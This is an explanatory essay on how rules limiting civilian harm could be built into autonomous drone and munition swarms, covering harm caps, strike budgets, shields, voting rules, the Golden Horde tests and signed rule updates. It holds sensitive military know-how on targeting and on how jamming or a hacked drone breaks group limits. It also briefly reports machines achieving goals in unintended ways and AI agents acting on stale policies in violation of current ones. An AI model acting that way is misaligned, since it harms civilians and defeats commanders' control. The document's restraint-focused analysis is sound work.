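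Proportionality allows more harm for a greater military advantage, which could be a legal defense of the weighted sum. But the officer in the example raised A's priority because A was about to leave, which made the attack more urgent without increasing its military advantage. A single number for both urgency and advantage doesn't show which of them changed. It would be safer to store them separately and use only the advantage in any test of harm.

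The cap has weaknesses too. It allows an attack with an expected harm of 0.19 but forbids one at 0.21, and it fails if the software estimates A's harm at 0.1 instead of 0.5. A cap on each attack also doesn't limit the total harm from many attacks, which requires a group-level rule. The cap's main advantage is that changing it can require a senior commander's approval, while staff remain free to change priorities throughout the day.

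### When the rules cannot all be met

Bans on attacking never conflict with one another, because a machine can obey all of them by holding fire. Rules about movement can conflict, because a damaged drone may have no route that obeys every rule, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop and wait for new orders.

Researchers working on self-driving cars developed ordered rulebooks for this kind of problem. Each rule has a violation score, v, which is zero if the vehicle obeys the rule and grows with the seriousness of the breach. The planner compares the possible plans on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie:

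choose the plan with the smallest v1; among those, the smallest v2; and so on

The search for such a plan is called minimum-violation planning. Suppose the damaged drone's rules, in order of priority, are not to endanger people on the ground, to stay out of neutral airspace and to return home. It could fly home over a town, fly home through neutral airspace, or crash in an empty field. The planner chooses the field, because that breaks only the lowest-priority rule. If there are people in the field, it chooses the route through neutral airspace.

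A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked, for instance because the people who wrote it couldn't agree on an order. The planner may then find two plans, neither ranked above the other, and a person or another rule has to decide.

This method is risky for decisions to use force, because a minimum-violation planner always returns a plan. If someone ranks "stop the convoy" above "spare the hospital", the planner will attack the hospital when there is no other way to stop the convoy. Designers should therefore keep prohibitions on force outside the rulebook and apply them first. Self-defence is harder, because a duty to protect troops can conflict with a ban on striking a house. General Allen's 2012 order settled that conflict in advance by making an exception for self-defence.

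### How a group shares out its tasks

Once the targets have scores, the group has to decide which machine does what. In an auction, each machine calculates how well it could do each task, given factors such as its position and remaining fuel, and sends the result as a bid. The best bidder gets the task. A central computer can run the auction, or the machines can run it themselves using a consensus method. Each machine keeps a table of the best known bid for each task, shares it with its neighbours and updates it when a neighbour's table has a better bid. After enough exchanges, all the tables should match. If messages get lost, two machines may go to the same target.

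An auction works properly only if a bid of 10 means the same thing from every bidder. Suppose two drones are choosing between A and B, and only the second has received the message raising A to 20. Leaving distance aside, the first drone bids 2.5 for A and the second bids 12.5. The second drone wins and attacks A, although the first drone's list put B ahead, so a single member with a looser list can change which target is attacked.

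The same problem arises when a commander lowers A's priority to protect people nearby. A drone that misses the message still has the old, higher value, so it can outbid the others for A. Engineers could attach a version number to each bid and have the group ignore bids based on old lists, but that doesn't restrain a drone that has lost all contact with the group. If every drone carries the same cap from launch, however, a difference between their lists changes only the order of permitted attacks.

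Conflicting demands can also paralyse a single robot in the swarm. *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models two teams of machines fighting each other. Each machine is in one of five states, such as searching, escaping or supporting a teammate, and the conditions for several states can be met at once. The machine may then "jitter", switching back and forth between incompatible actions, or get stuck in one state.

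Their remedy is a neural network that takes in data about the machine, its teammates and the enemy, and estimates which state should come next. It outperformed the other methods they tested. But the order of a machine's duties then depends on a trained network, so a military lawyer could not look up whether escaping comes before supporting a teammate, as they could with a fixed ranking, which would be cruder.

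### Brimstone and the V2U

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile is an early example of a weapon that uses a priority queue. CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates its entry into service to 2005. A crew can program it to search a set area for vehicles the crew cannot see. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, the first missile in a salvo attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next-highest, and so on.

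Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland of the Royal Air Force described this a little differently in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (2006). He explained that in an attack on a column of vehicles, each missile engages the "nth target", depending on the number of weapons and the order of release. Army Technology, a trade site, also refers to "sequentially numbered" targets. These descriptions suggest that the queue follows a count of the vehicles and may have nothing to do with their importance. A commander could therefore be wrong to assume that the first missile would attack the most valuable vehicle.

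Brimstone's limits matter more for civilians than its queue does. Each missile has set points where it starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. These work as prohibitions because a vehicle outside the search area never enters the queue. In 2006 a data link was still listed as a future improvement, so the missiles could not share information about a miss. In the first operational salvo, in Libya in September 2011, British aircraft destroyed seven or eight armoured vehicles and reported no collateral damage, according to CSIS. By then the air force had added a laser seeker, requested urgently in 2007, that lets a person mark the exact target. A numbered queue works much better against a column of tanks in open country than against a single pickup truck in a village.

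Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly choose targets using a queue that can adjust during the attack. The Straits Times describes drones with wings of different colours, where a red one, for example, takes the highest-priority target and an orange one takes the next. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over the first drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind will follow it. Keeping order by sight gives the enemy no radio signal to jam, but smoke or cloud could break up the queue.

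The evidence that the drones' wing colours set their order of attack is thin. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says only that the drones may use the wing markings to recognise one another, and calls even this "inferential". Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) also mentions recognition but no ranking. It cites a Ukrainian account of seven V2Us that attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in May 2025. If that account is right, the drones' coordination did not protect the people at the market, because even a perfect order of attack determines only which drone attacks first.

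Newer Western systems use radio links to reassign targets. MBDA, the company that makes Brimstone, is developing software called Orchestrike for its Spear missiles. Aviation Week reported that the mission-planning system scores targets by priority, and that if the missiles assigned to the top target are lost, missiles assigned to lower-priority targets replace them. A company representative told FlightGlobal that the missiles detect a loss from "a lack of communications". The American company Auterion says its Nemyx software also directs drones to attack targets in priority order and replaces lost drones. The networked bombs in the US Air Force's Golden Horde tests also followed priorities set in advance.

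But a missile may also be silent because the enemy is jamming its radio. If another missile is then reassigned to its target, both could hit it, even though planners had estimated the harm from only one. The rule-checking layer should therefore treat every reassignment as a new attack and run all the checks again.

### Should commanders answer for the weights?

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants commanders to set the weights and take responsibility for them. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight lawfully on the ground. He writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that recent progress in AI has changed his mind. A person who approves strikes already trades military effect against civilian harm, and confidence against time pressure. Omand thinks a machine could make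 the same trades using weights from a commander, and log them for investigators. If the machine gets it wrong, the person accountable is "the commander who set the weights". He considers this better than trying to reconstruct a decision someone made in three seconds under fire.

Elands, Huizing and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had published a more detailed scheme in 2019. They call the scoring formula a goal function and divide the work of writing it. The legislature sets the ethical and legal part, which the public can inspect. The government and military authorities set the strategic goals and the ROE, and the commander writes the mission goals within those limits. The machine may never change the function. The team argues against relying on rules alone because nobody can write a rule for every situation, and when two rules conflict, someone has to make a trade-off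 anyway.

This division of labour partly answers Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, who asked in tportal's *'Zona uništenja' bez ljudskog nadzora?* whose morality the drones would follow. In TNO's view, they would follow that of the country's elected legislature, although the civilians at risk usually live elsewhere.

Many people object to putting a number on a life. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) replies that if people do not give a powerful AI system their full preferences, "we leave those choices to some non-human process". That is a fair point about any machine that has to choose between two harmful actions, but it is weaker for a weapon, which can usually hold fire and leave the choice to a person.

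The more serious objection is that no one can foresee the results of a set of weights. According to RTVI's *«Нашелся крайний»*, a Russian news report, Omand's version has six moral variables with adjustable priority levels. If each had five levels, there would be 15,625 (5⁶) possible settings, and each could give different results in every new situation. Nobody could check them all by hand, though a person could check the short missions that Brutzman and colleagues designed.

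Simulation would help. The TNO team wants commanders to be able to ask how the system would act in hypothetical cases, and simply removing target B in a test would show that the system then attacks A. But simulation can reveal only the problems that someone thought to test for. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), Aliman and Leon Kester of the TNO team warned of "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted because people specified the goal badly.

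The estimates that go into the formula are even harder to foresee than its results. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that many AI weapons are black boxes that adapt in real time. Omand's log could prove that the commander set the weight on harm at 15, but it would not explain why a trained network put the expected harm at 0.1 when there was a school next door. The commander's part of the decision would therefore be much easier to trace than the machine's, which could be unfair to the commander.

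Situations also change after the commander has set the weights. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, imagine a United Nations base under attack by dozens of small drones while refugees approach on foot. The commander loses the video showing where the refugees are, so she switches the defences to automatic because they are designed to avoid shooting at drones above people. This works until refugees report that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village. She must then decide whether to send her observation drone there and stop countering the attack. Under the paper's approach, a person must take over whenever the function doesn't cover the situation, but she had switched to automatic because she could no longer see enough to do the job safely herself.

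Michael Carey, who works on AI governance, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the right settings for fast attack drones can change "block by block and hour by hour". A commander needs a radio link to change them, but jamming often cuts that link, which is one reason armed forces want autonomy. Carey would tie the settings to areas and times loaded before launch.

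One part of the TNO scheme seems likely to weaken restraint. The commander can veto a plan or abort a mission, but anyone who intervenes against the machine's plan is accountable for disregarding the limits set from above and may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. That makes sense when an officer orders an attack the machine rejected, but it also gives officers a reason not to stop an attack the machine recommended. It would be better to let anyone in the chain of command stop an attack without having to defend the decision in court.

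The 2019 paper also mentions, as "an interesting option", coding some rules such as the ROE as a "red line" that the weights cannot override. The team accepts that this may in theory produce less useful results, but expects people to trust and understand such a system more easily. The example of A and B suggests that the red line should be compulsory, because commanders will sometimes get the weights wrong. With a red line, that mistake would usually lead the group to attack permitted targets in a poor order, whereas without one it could lead to an attack the commander would never have approved.

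## How can a rule bind the whole group and not only each machine?

Suppose each of eight drones has the cap of 0.2 expected harm from the earlier example, and each finds a target at exactly 0.2. Every attack passes the check, but their total expected harm is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the commander wanted the whole operation to stay within 1.0, the group has exceeded that limit without any drone breaking a rule. The true total could be higher, because two small strikes on the same building might bring it down when neither would alone.

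A group-level rule limits what the machines do together. It may cap a total, as here, or the number at any one time, such as no more than two drones over a town. It may also set an order of events, for instance that no drone attacks until two have looked at the target from different sides. A drone can't check rules like these with its own sensors alone. It has to know what the others are doing, or someone has to arrange things before launch so that it doesn't need to.

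### A budget for strikes

The simplest way to enforce the cap of 1.0 is a shared budget. Each drone has to reserve 0.2 from the budget before attacking, and its rule-checking layer blocks the attack if too little is left. Five drones can attack and the other three hold fire. If drones attacked before reporting, two of them could both use the last 0.2.

Suppose jamming splits the group into two halves of four drones each before any has attacked. Each half still has a record of the full 1.0, which is enough for all four of its drones, so the total can reach 1.6 again.

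Better software cannot solve this. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) studied AI agents that spend a shared allowance, such as money or paid requests. They showed that when the group is divided, a shared unit of the allowance cannot safely stay available to every part. A part that has lost contact cannot tell whether another part has spent the last unit, so rules that let it spend the unit while it is available would also let it spend the unit after it is gone. An isolated part must therefore stop spending, unless someone has already assigned it units of its own.

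Database engineers have long assigned units in advance. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, designed a "bounded counter" for databases with copies in several parts of the world. Each copy holds a share of a limited quantity, such as the stock of a product, and can draw on that share without contacting the others.

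Strikes are harder to divide. An equal share of 1.0 among eight drones is 0.125, but one attack uses 0.2, so no drone could attack. The commander could instead give five drones one strike each and the other three none. The cap then holds even if the radio fails. But a drone with a strike may crash or find nothing to attack, while one without a strike circles a target that the rules would have permitted. This waste seems worth accepting for a limit on civilian harm, because an unused strike gives up some military advantage, whereas an extra one may kill civilians. While the radio works, drones could also pass strikes to one another, provided the giver deletes its strike before the receiver can use it. A lost message would then destroy a strike instead of duplicating it.

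Lost messages can also cause a group to exceed its budget. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent sends a payment, the reply goes missing, and its controller assumes that the agent has failed and refunds the money. A second agent spends the refund, and then the first payment goes through. Similarly, if a drone attacks and its report is lost, the group may presume that it was shot down and give its strike to another drone. The makers of the Orchestrike missile software plan to treat silence as a sign that a missile has been lost, which would be dangerous in a group with a strike budget.

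Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment on the books until there is proof that it did not happen, and otherwise to write it off for good:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

The budget held in their tests despite crashes, repeated messages and broken links. However, their payments pass through a gateway that can confirm what happened. A downed drone with its warhead still aboard usually can't confirm anything, so a drone group would probably deduct many strikes it never made from its budget.

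Like the cap on each attack, a harm budget depends on accurate estimates of harm. If five attacks each have a true expected harm of 0.5, the total is 2.5, whatever the estimates were. A cap of five strikes doesn't depend on estimates, but it treats a strike in the desert and one in a town as equal. Because each limit has a weakness, a careful commander would set both.

### Proving that a plan keeps to the numbers

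Engineers have several ways to prove that a group will obey a rule, mostly developed for robots that must not collide or crowd an area. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, created a formal language for rules about numbers of robots. Its basic statement is a pair, [task, m], which is true if at least m robots satisfy the task. To write a cap, a planner denies such a statement. "Never more than two robots on the bridge" becomes:

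always not [on the bridge, 3]

The language is "temporal" because it includes words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can also express an order of events.

In the team's main example, ten robots respond to an emergency on a map of 100 squares. They must obey eight rules, including the cap on the bridge and a ban on entering it until robots have inspected it from both sides. A program plans every robot's path in advance, so robots that follow their paths obey all the rules without exchanging messages.

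In the first solution, a robot drove onto the bridge at the same step as the inspection, so a short delay to one inspector would have broken the rule. The team then asked for paths that would still work if the robots fell up to two steps out of sync. In the new solution, no robot entered the bridge until two steps after the inspection. Real ground robots followed these paths in a laboratory and kept to the rules.

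Tolerating delays can make planning much slower. With the general method, planning took about 17 minutes when it allowed for no delay and more than nine hours when it allowed for two steps, although a method tailored to grid maps needed only about five minutes. A simpler version of the language, for identical robots, handled 500 robots in about 13 seconds on a problem that the general method had not solved after an hour. Counting rules also scaled fairly well in *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). The main optimisation step took little longer as the group grew, although the researchers also widened the bridge in their test as they added robots. The time needed to plan the robots' movements rose in proportion to their number.

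The guarantee covers the plan, so it no longer holds if events depart from the plan by more than the allowance. Planners could use it to limit how many drones cross a town at once. It helps little with targets discovered after launch.

### Shields for robots that learn

Robots that learn by trial and error have no written plan to check, so a layer called a shield checks their actions against the rule. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, first put a single shield over a whole group. At each step the shield receives every robot's proposed action. If the combination would break the rule, the shield substitutes a safe one, changing as few robots' actions as possible. To build the shield, the developers treat the rule as a game against the surroundings and keep only the positions from which the robots can always avoid losing.

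On four small simulated maps, pairs of robots with this shield never collided. But the team could not build one for more than two robots on those maps. Each robot had five possible moves, so two robots had 5² = 25 joint moves, and eight would have 5⁸ = 390,625.

The team then divided the map into blocks and gave each block its own shield. A robot about to cross into another block needs approval from the shields of both blocks; otherwise it stays put. With this arrangement, four simulated robots had no collisions in 20,000 training runs. Without it, they had about 207 in one scenario and 14,419 in another.

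These experiments also support using prohibitions rather than weighted penalties. When the team raised the penalty for collisions to prevent them, robots using one learning method still collided, and on two maps they stopped heading for their destinations.

Dividing a shield by place works for collisions because a drone in one block can't hit a drone in another. A cap on total strikes covers every block at once, so each block's shield would need its own share of the allowed strikes, with the same waste as before.

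More recent methods try to give each robot its own shield. Splitting a central shield into pieces can lose information that the robots need to coordinate, according to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) develops one answer, which is to prove safety in sequence. Engineers show that robot 1 stays within certain bounds, then that robot 2 is safe as long as robot 1 does so, and so on. The contract-based method certifies such guarantees, or "contracts", before the robots start learning. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), robots that could observe only part of their surroundings avoided all collisions when they used the better of two shields. However, a proof that relies on contracts can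 fail if even one robot breaks its contract, as a damaged or hacked drone may do.

### Barrier functions

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, used control barrier functions, which correct a robot's movements continuously. A barrier function, h, is a number that is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may let h fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero:

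rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h³

A larger γ lets the robot approach the edge faster. At the edge, h is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero and h cannot fall further.

For two robots, h is the highest closing speed at which they could still brake in time, minus their actual closing speed. The highest safe speed is:

√(2 × combined braking × spare distance)

If the robots can brake at a combined 2 metres per second squared and have 4 metres to spare, they may approach each other at up to √(2 × 2 × 4) = 4 metres per second. At every moment, the software picks the command that meets this condition for all neighbours and is closest to the planner's original.

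Six simulated robots and four real ones swapped places through a crowded centre without colliding. The laboratory where Sahin's team later ran its robots uses the same method to stop visitors' programs from causing crashes, according to *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robots can get stuck blocking one another, and that in a crowd there may be no command that meets all the conditions.

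Robots can avoid collisions pair by pair, so each needs only nearby information. A limit on the group's total requires information from further away. In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have each machine estimate the state of the others and add a margin so that the shared limit still holds. Their simulation also included machines that the group did not control.

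*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for machines to adjust their shares of a group limit. It builds on *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm* (2024), which deals with limits on the combined state of a group. Each machine starts with an equal share and trades slack with its neighbours. One machine's gain is always another's loss, so the total stays within the limit even if the trading stops halfway. The gains and losses cancel only if both neighbours use the same figures, so lost messages could probably stop them from cancelling. The team tested the method only in simulation.

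Some of the same team's rules treat a very large swarm as a density, like a gas, and limit the share of the swarm that can be inside a forbidden area. For a swarm of 1,000 drones, a 1 percent limit would allow ten over a hospital. A rule for the whole group therefore can't replace a ban that applies to every drone.

Mitsos, Haesaert and Liu (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Counting Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems*, combined barrier functions with counting, so that a group can follow a rule about how many robots meet a condition without a plan made in advance. Each robot gets a score that is zero or higher if it meets the condition. The rule "at least three robots must meet it" is therefore satisfied when the third-highest score is zero or higher. In their example, four robots score 0.8, 0.45, −0.2 and −0.4. The third-highest score is −0.2, so the group falls just short. The controller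 steers the robots to correct this, without anyone having to choose which three will meet the condition. Caps work the same way, since "at most two of ten inside the area" means "at least eight of ten outside it". The software uses a slightly pessimistic version of the score, so its errors are on the safe side. But the method relies on a central controller that receives the state of every robot, and jamming could cut off that information.

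### Eight drones outdoors

Very few of these methods have been tested outside a simulator or laboratory. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers on controlling or checking swarms. Only 8 percent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 percent used more than three drones.

Their own experiment used eight small drones over a field. Every half second, each drone calculated the space it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the result. If that space overlapped with another drone's, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear. The team then ordered the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, even though only about 60 percent of their messages arrived.

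Repeating messages made up for the losses. If each message has a 40 percent chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent. This assumes the losses are independent, which would not hold under jamming, because a jammer would block all five. A drone in this experiment also kept flying if it heard nothing. Under a strike budget, a drone that heard nothing would have to be barred from attacking.

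A score of 140 out of 140 is impressive but is not a guarantee. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that failed 1 percent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in four. Phillips and colleagues calculated that the onboard computers could handle checks for nearly 4,000 drones, but they expect the radio network to overload at a much smaller number.

### Must all agree, or is a leader enough?

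The drones also need a composition rule, which combines their separate judgements into one decision. Suppose three drones look at a civilian truck, and each has a 0.1 chance of mistaking it for a military one. If their mistakes are independent, the group's chance of error under each rule is:

- All must agree: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- A majority decides: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.
- A leader decides: 0.1.

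Out of 100 civilian trucks, the group would wrongly approve an attack on an average of 10 if a leader decides, about 3 if a majority decides, and 0.1 if all the machines must agree.

These figures make unanimity look a hundred times safer than a leader, but they assume that the drones' errors are independent. Drones from one production line usually run the same recognition software. If that software has learned to treat a certain kind of truck as military, all three drones will make the same mistake. If all errors are shared in this way, the chance of error is 0.1 under every rule, and the extra votes add nothing. Partly shared errors also remove much of the benefit of voting. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each drone's mistakes come from a cause that misleads all three.

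| Rule | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared | Chance of missing a real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| Majority | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| Leader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that each drone independently fails to recognise a real military truck one time in ten. If the vote must be unanimous, the group then misses more than a quarter of these trucks, because one drone's failure to recognise the truck stops the attack. A group of ten would miss about 65 percent. Commanders will be tempted to relax the rule, and the votes still required could then add little safety.

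Different kinds of evidence would help more than extra votes. A heat sensor and a camera, or two programs trained on different data, are less likely to fail together. In the hospital-ship scenario from the Naval Postgraduate School, three identical drones would all have picked up the false warship signals and voted to attack.

In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli, a specialist in the governance of autonomous systems, writes that small Ukrainian teams early in the war in Ukraine attacked only when each member's own threshold was met. In Russian long-range strikes, the article says, one lead element often coordinates and the rest follow, so anyone who deceives the leader deceives them all. Oktenli also warns that an enemy could slowly corrupt a swarm's shared picture of the battlefield. The swarm's records would still look orderly because its members would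 agree with one another.

In Oktenli's remaining pattern, a large distributed operation, the plan succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and commanders accept that many will not. Unlike in a majority vote, the drones don't have to agree on what a target is. If eight drones each act on their own identification and each has an independent 0.1 chance of error, the chance that at least one attacks the wrong thing is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. Requiring enough drones to arrive is therefore much riskier than requiring enough drones to agree. His main concern is that designers set the composition rule long before a mission and so help determine who can answer for a mistake.

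A leader's decision need not override the limits on each member. In *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, Cullen, Karafili and colleagues imagine a flood-monitoring swarm with drones from two countries. The lead drone asks two others to cross a no-fly zone to search for a crashed aircrew. One country's rules permit this if the task is important enough, while the other's require approval from one of its senior officers. Each drone follows its own country's rules, so only one of the two may go. The same design would be sensible for armed swarms, with a leader able to choose among permitted actions but never to lift another drone's prohibition. The scenario does not cover the loss of the lead drone, although the researchers expect that poor communications could break a swarm into fragments.

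### Why group behaviour is hard to test

Even when every machine has sound rules, a group's emergent behaviour can surprise its designers, and testers can't find it by examining one drone at a time. They also can't test every case, because the number of combinations grows as fast as it did for the shields. Cullen and colleagues warn that individual behaviours that avoid unwanted results become harder to find as a swarm gets larger.

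Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, ran large numbers of simulations to see how group size affects performance. Their scenarios were a clash between two swarms, a search in which some machines are lost, and a pursuit of scattering targets. Performance sometimes had sharp break points, where a small change in numbers separated success from failure, and the team found that intuition or simple calculation often can't predict where these lie. Research they cite shows that adding machines can even make a group perform worse, for instance through crowding.

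After enough runs, the results fit fairly simple formulas, so simulation can reveal patterns that nobody would have guessed. But Clark and colleagues measured task success rather than rule-breaking, and they left the comparison with real hardware to later research. If rule-breaking has similar break points, a test in which eight drones break no rules is weak evidence that eighty drones would break none.

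In the search scenario, communication between the machines changed how results varied with group size, not just the results themselves. A swarm that passed its test may therefore behave like a different system if it loses its radio links. Testers would need to repeat their trials with broken links and missing members, at the size the commander intends to use.

Assigning strikes to specific drones before launch avoids part of this problem. A drone without an assigned strike can't attack, however the group behaves, and testers can check this one machine at a time. But the cap wouldn't prevent the five drones with strikes from all attacking the same street.

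## How can the rules be changed after launch?

Rules that a commander sets before launch may be out of date by the time the drones arrive. Families may take shelter in a school that was empty that morning, or two governments may agree on a ceasefire. The commander then has to change the rules for drones already in the air, some of which may be out of radio contact.

### The Golden Horde flights

The best public evidence that people can redirect a group of weapons in flight comes from Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme that tested guided bombs able to share data and divide up targets. Before each flight, planners loaded the bombs with ROE and a "playbook" of group behaviours, or plays, that the bombs switched on or off when certain conditions held. *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2021), a fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, compares this to an American football team switching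 plays just before the ball is in motion. The bombs could choose only from the plays they carried and attack only targets or groups of targets that a person had already selected. Their ROE also specified what to do if they found no acceptable option.

The programme used the term "rules of engagement" rather loosely, for constraints that a mission planner loaded, including target priorities.

On 15 December 2020 an F-16 fighter released two of the bombs. They made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under their ROE the jammer was not the top priority, so they selected the two top-priority targets instead. But according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, an error in loading the software kept the guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, and the bombs hit a fail-safe location. Air & Space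 Forces Magazine (2021) described the result as a new obstacle for the programme, while the programme's principal investigator was "very pleased".

For anyone trying to limit force, the fail-safe location may be the most useful part of that test. A falling bomb can't hover or return, so it has to land somewhere even when it has no valid target. Choosing a safe spot is easy on a test range, but in a war someone has to find an empty place in advance, and it may no longer be empty when the bomb lands.

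Engineers corrected a software fault after the first flight. In the second flight, in February 2021, four bombs flew together. They identified a target that appeared during the test, assigned themselves to several targets under the preloaded rules of engagement, and struck at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*.

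The last flight, on 25 May 2021, came closest to a change of rules. After two F-16s released six bombs, a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target. Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* (2021) reported that the message directed them to abandon their course and go after the new target. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* says that this was the programme's first in-flight update and that the bombs struck every planned target.

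So a message from outside can redirect a group of weapons after release, but this one changed a target and left the ROE and the playbook unchanged. The Air Force reported no attempt to jam the bombs' radios, send them a forged message or cut one bomb off from the rest, conditions that make updates hard. The programme then moved mostly into simulation. The general heading Air Force Materiel Command told reporters that the technology would not yet become a programme of record, which has its own place in the budget.

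More recent flights have changed an aircraft's behavior in midair, but only one aircraft at a time. In February 2026, an uncrewed jet switched between two companies' autonomy software during a flight, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported. That October, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026), a fighter pilot sent broad instructions to a jet of the same type, and its software worked out how to carry them out. Changing a single aircraft avoids the risk that half the group is still following the old instructions.

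### Getting a new rule to every machine

Imagine eight drones flying under version 3 of their rules. The commander issues version 4, which bans attacks near the school.

Each drone first has to check that the message is genuine, usually by means of a digital signature. The commander's computer signs the message with a secret key, and the drones check the signature with a matching public key. Since the drones carry only the public key, an enemy who captures one can't use it to sign new rules. A drone that relays the message can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

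A signature does not prove that a message is recent. An enemy could record version 2, which perhaps allowed more, and broadcast it again an hour later with its genuine signature. Drones should therefore reject any version whose number is not higher than their own. The numbers also help when messages arrive out of order. *Capabilities for Distributed Authorization in Information-Centric Networking* (2023) gives the example of a device that is sent a permission, a withdrawal and then a new permission. If the device reads the withdrawal last, it wrongly acts as if it has no permission. The reverse mistake is worse with weapons, because an old permission that arrives after a withdrawal could allow a forbidden attack. If each version contains the full set of rules, a drone that missed version 4 can go straight to version 5.

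A drone may also have received approval for an attack before the rules changed. *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control* (2008), a study of permissions in computer networks, shows that a scheme in which users collect a permission first and use it later stops being safe once someone can revoke permissions. The drone's software should therefore check again at the last moment when the weapon can still turn away. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) sets out two conditions for software agents that would suit this check:

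- If someone withdrew this version of the permission before the attempt, refuse.
- If the thing the permission concerns has changed since someone granted it, refuse.

The second condition applies even when nobody has withdrawn permission. A drone might have permission to attack a truck on an empty road, and then a bus pulls up beside it. However, both conditions depend on the order in which the software records events. A drone that never received the withdrawal can't record it, so it will pass its own check and attack.

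An update must also reach the swarm's planner, not just its rule-checking layer. In experiments with teams of AI agents, *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) found that agents working from a stored copy of an old policy broke the current one in 120 of 240 cases. When they reread the policy before acting, they broke it once in 240. A version check on outdated proposals produced none of the 120 actions that the new policy authorised, while rereading produced all of them. If only the rule-checking layer had the new rules, a drone could keep proposing the same forbidden attack until its fuel ran out, while the troops it was meant to protect waited for help.

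Drones can spread the new version by including their version number in every routine message. When a drone with version 3 receives a message from one with version 4, it requests the missing rules. Each drone then sends the commander a confirmation. If only six of eight confirmations arrive, the commander can't tell whether the other two drones missed the update or received it but their replies were lost. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), on withdrawing permissions from software agents, warns that most of the damage can occur between sending a withdrawal and confirming it. Analyses that treat a withdrawal as instantaneous omit this interval.

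### When one of the drones is compromised

A hacked drone can't forge a signed rule, but it can ignore one, fail to pass it on or send a false confirmation. It can also corrupt the information that the drones use to coordinate. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) points out that data from a compromised link can corrupt a robot's own state, "possibly irreparably", and the robot may then pass the bad data to its neighbours. Sasanka Nagavalli's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University showed that changing only the times at which some robots update can shift the point on which a whole swarm agrees. Each drone should therefore take its rules of engagement only from a signed message, never from the swarm's consensus.

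The drones could still vote to expel a suspect member. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested this with a swarm that began with 12 robots and kept receiving new ones, each with a 50 percent chance of being malicious. If newcomers gained voting power too early, malicious robots could band together and vote out honest ones. With a more cautious setting, the number of clever malicious robots fell almost to zero. But the swarm also expelled many honest robots, because the detection method treated very similar estimates as a sign of collusion, and honest robots' estimates also become similar as they converge on the right answer.

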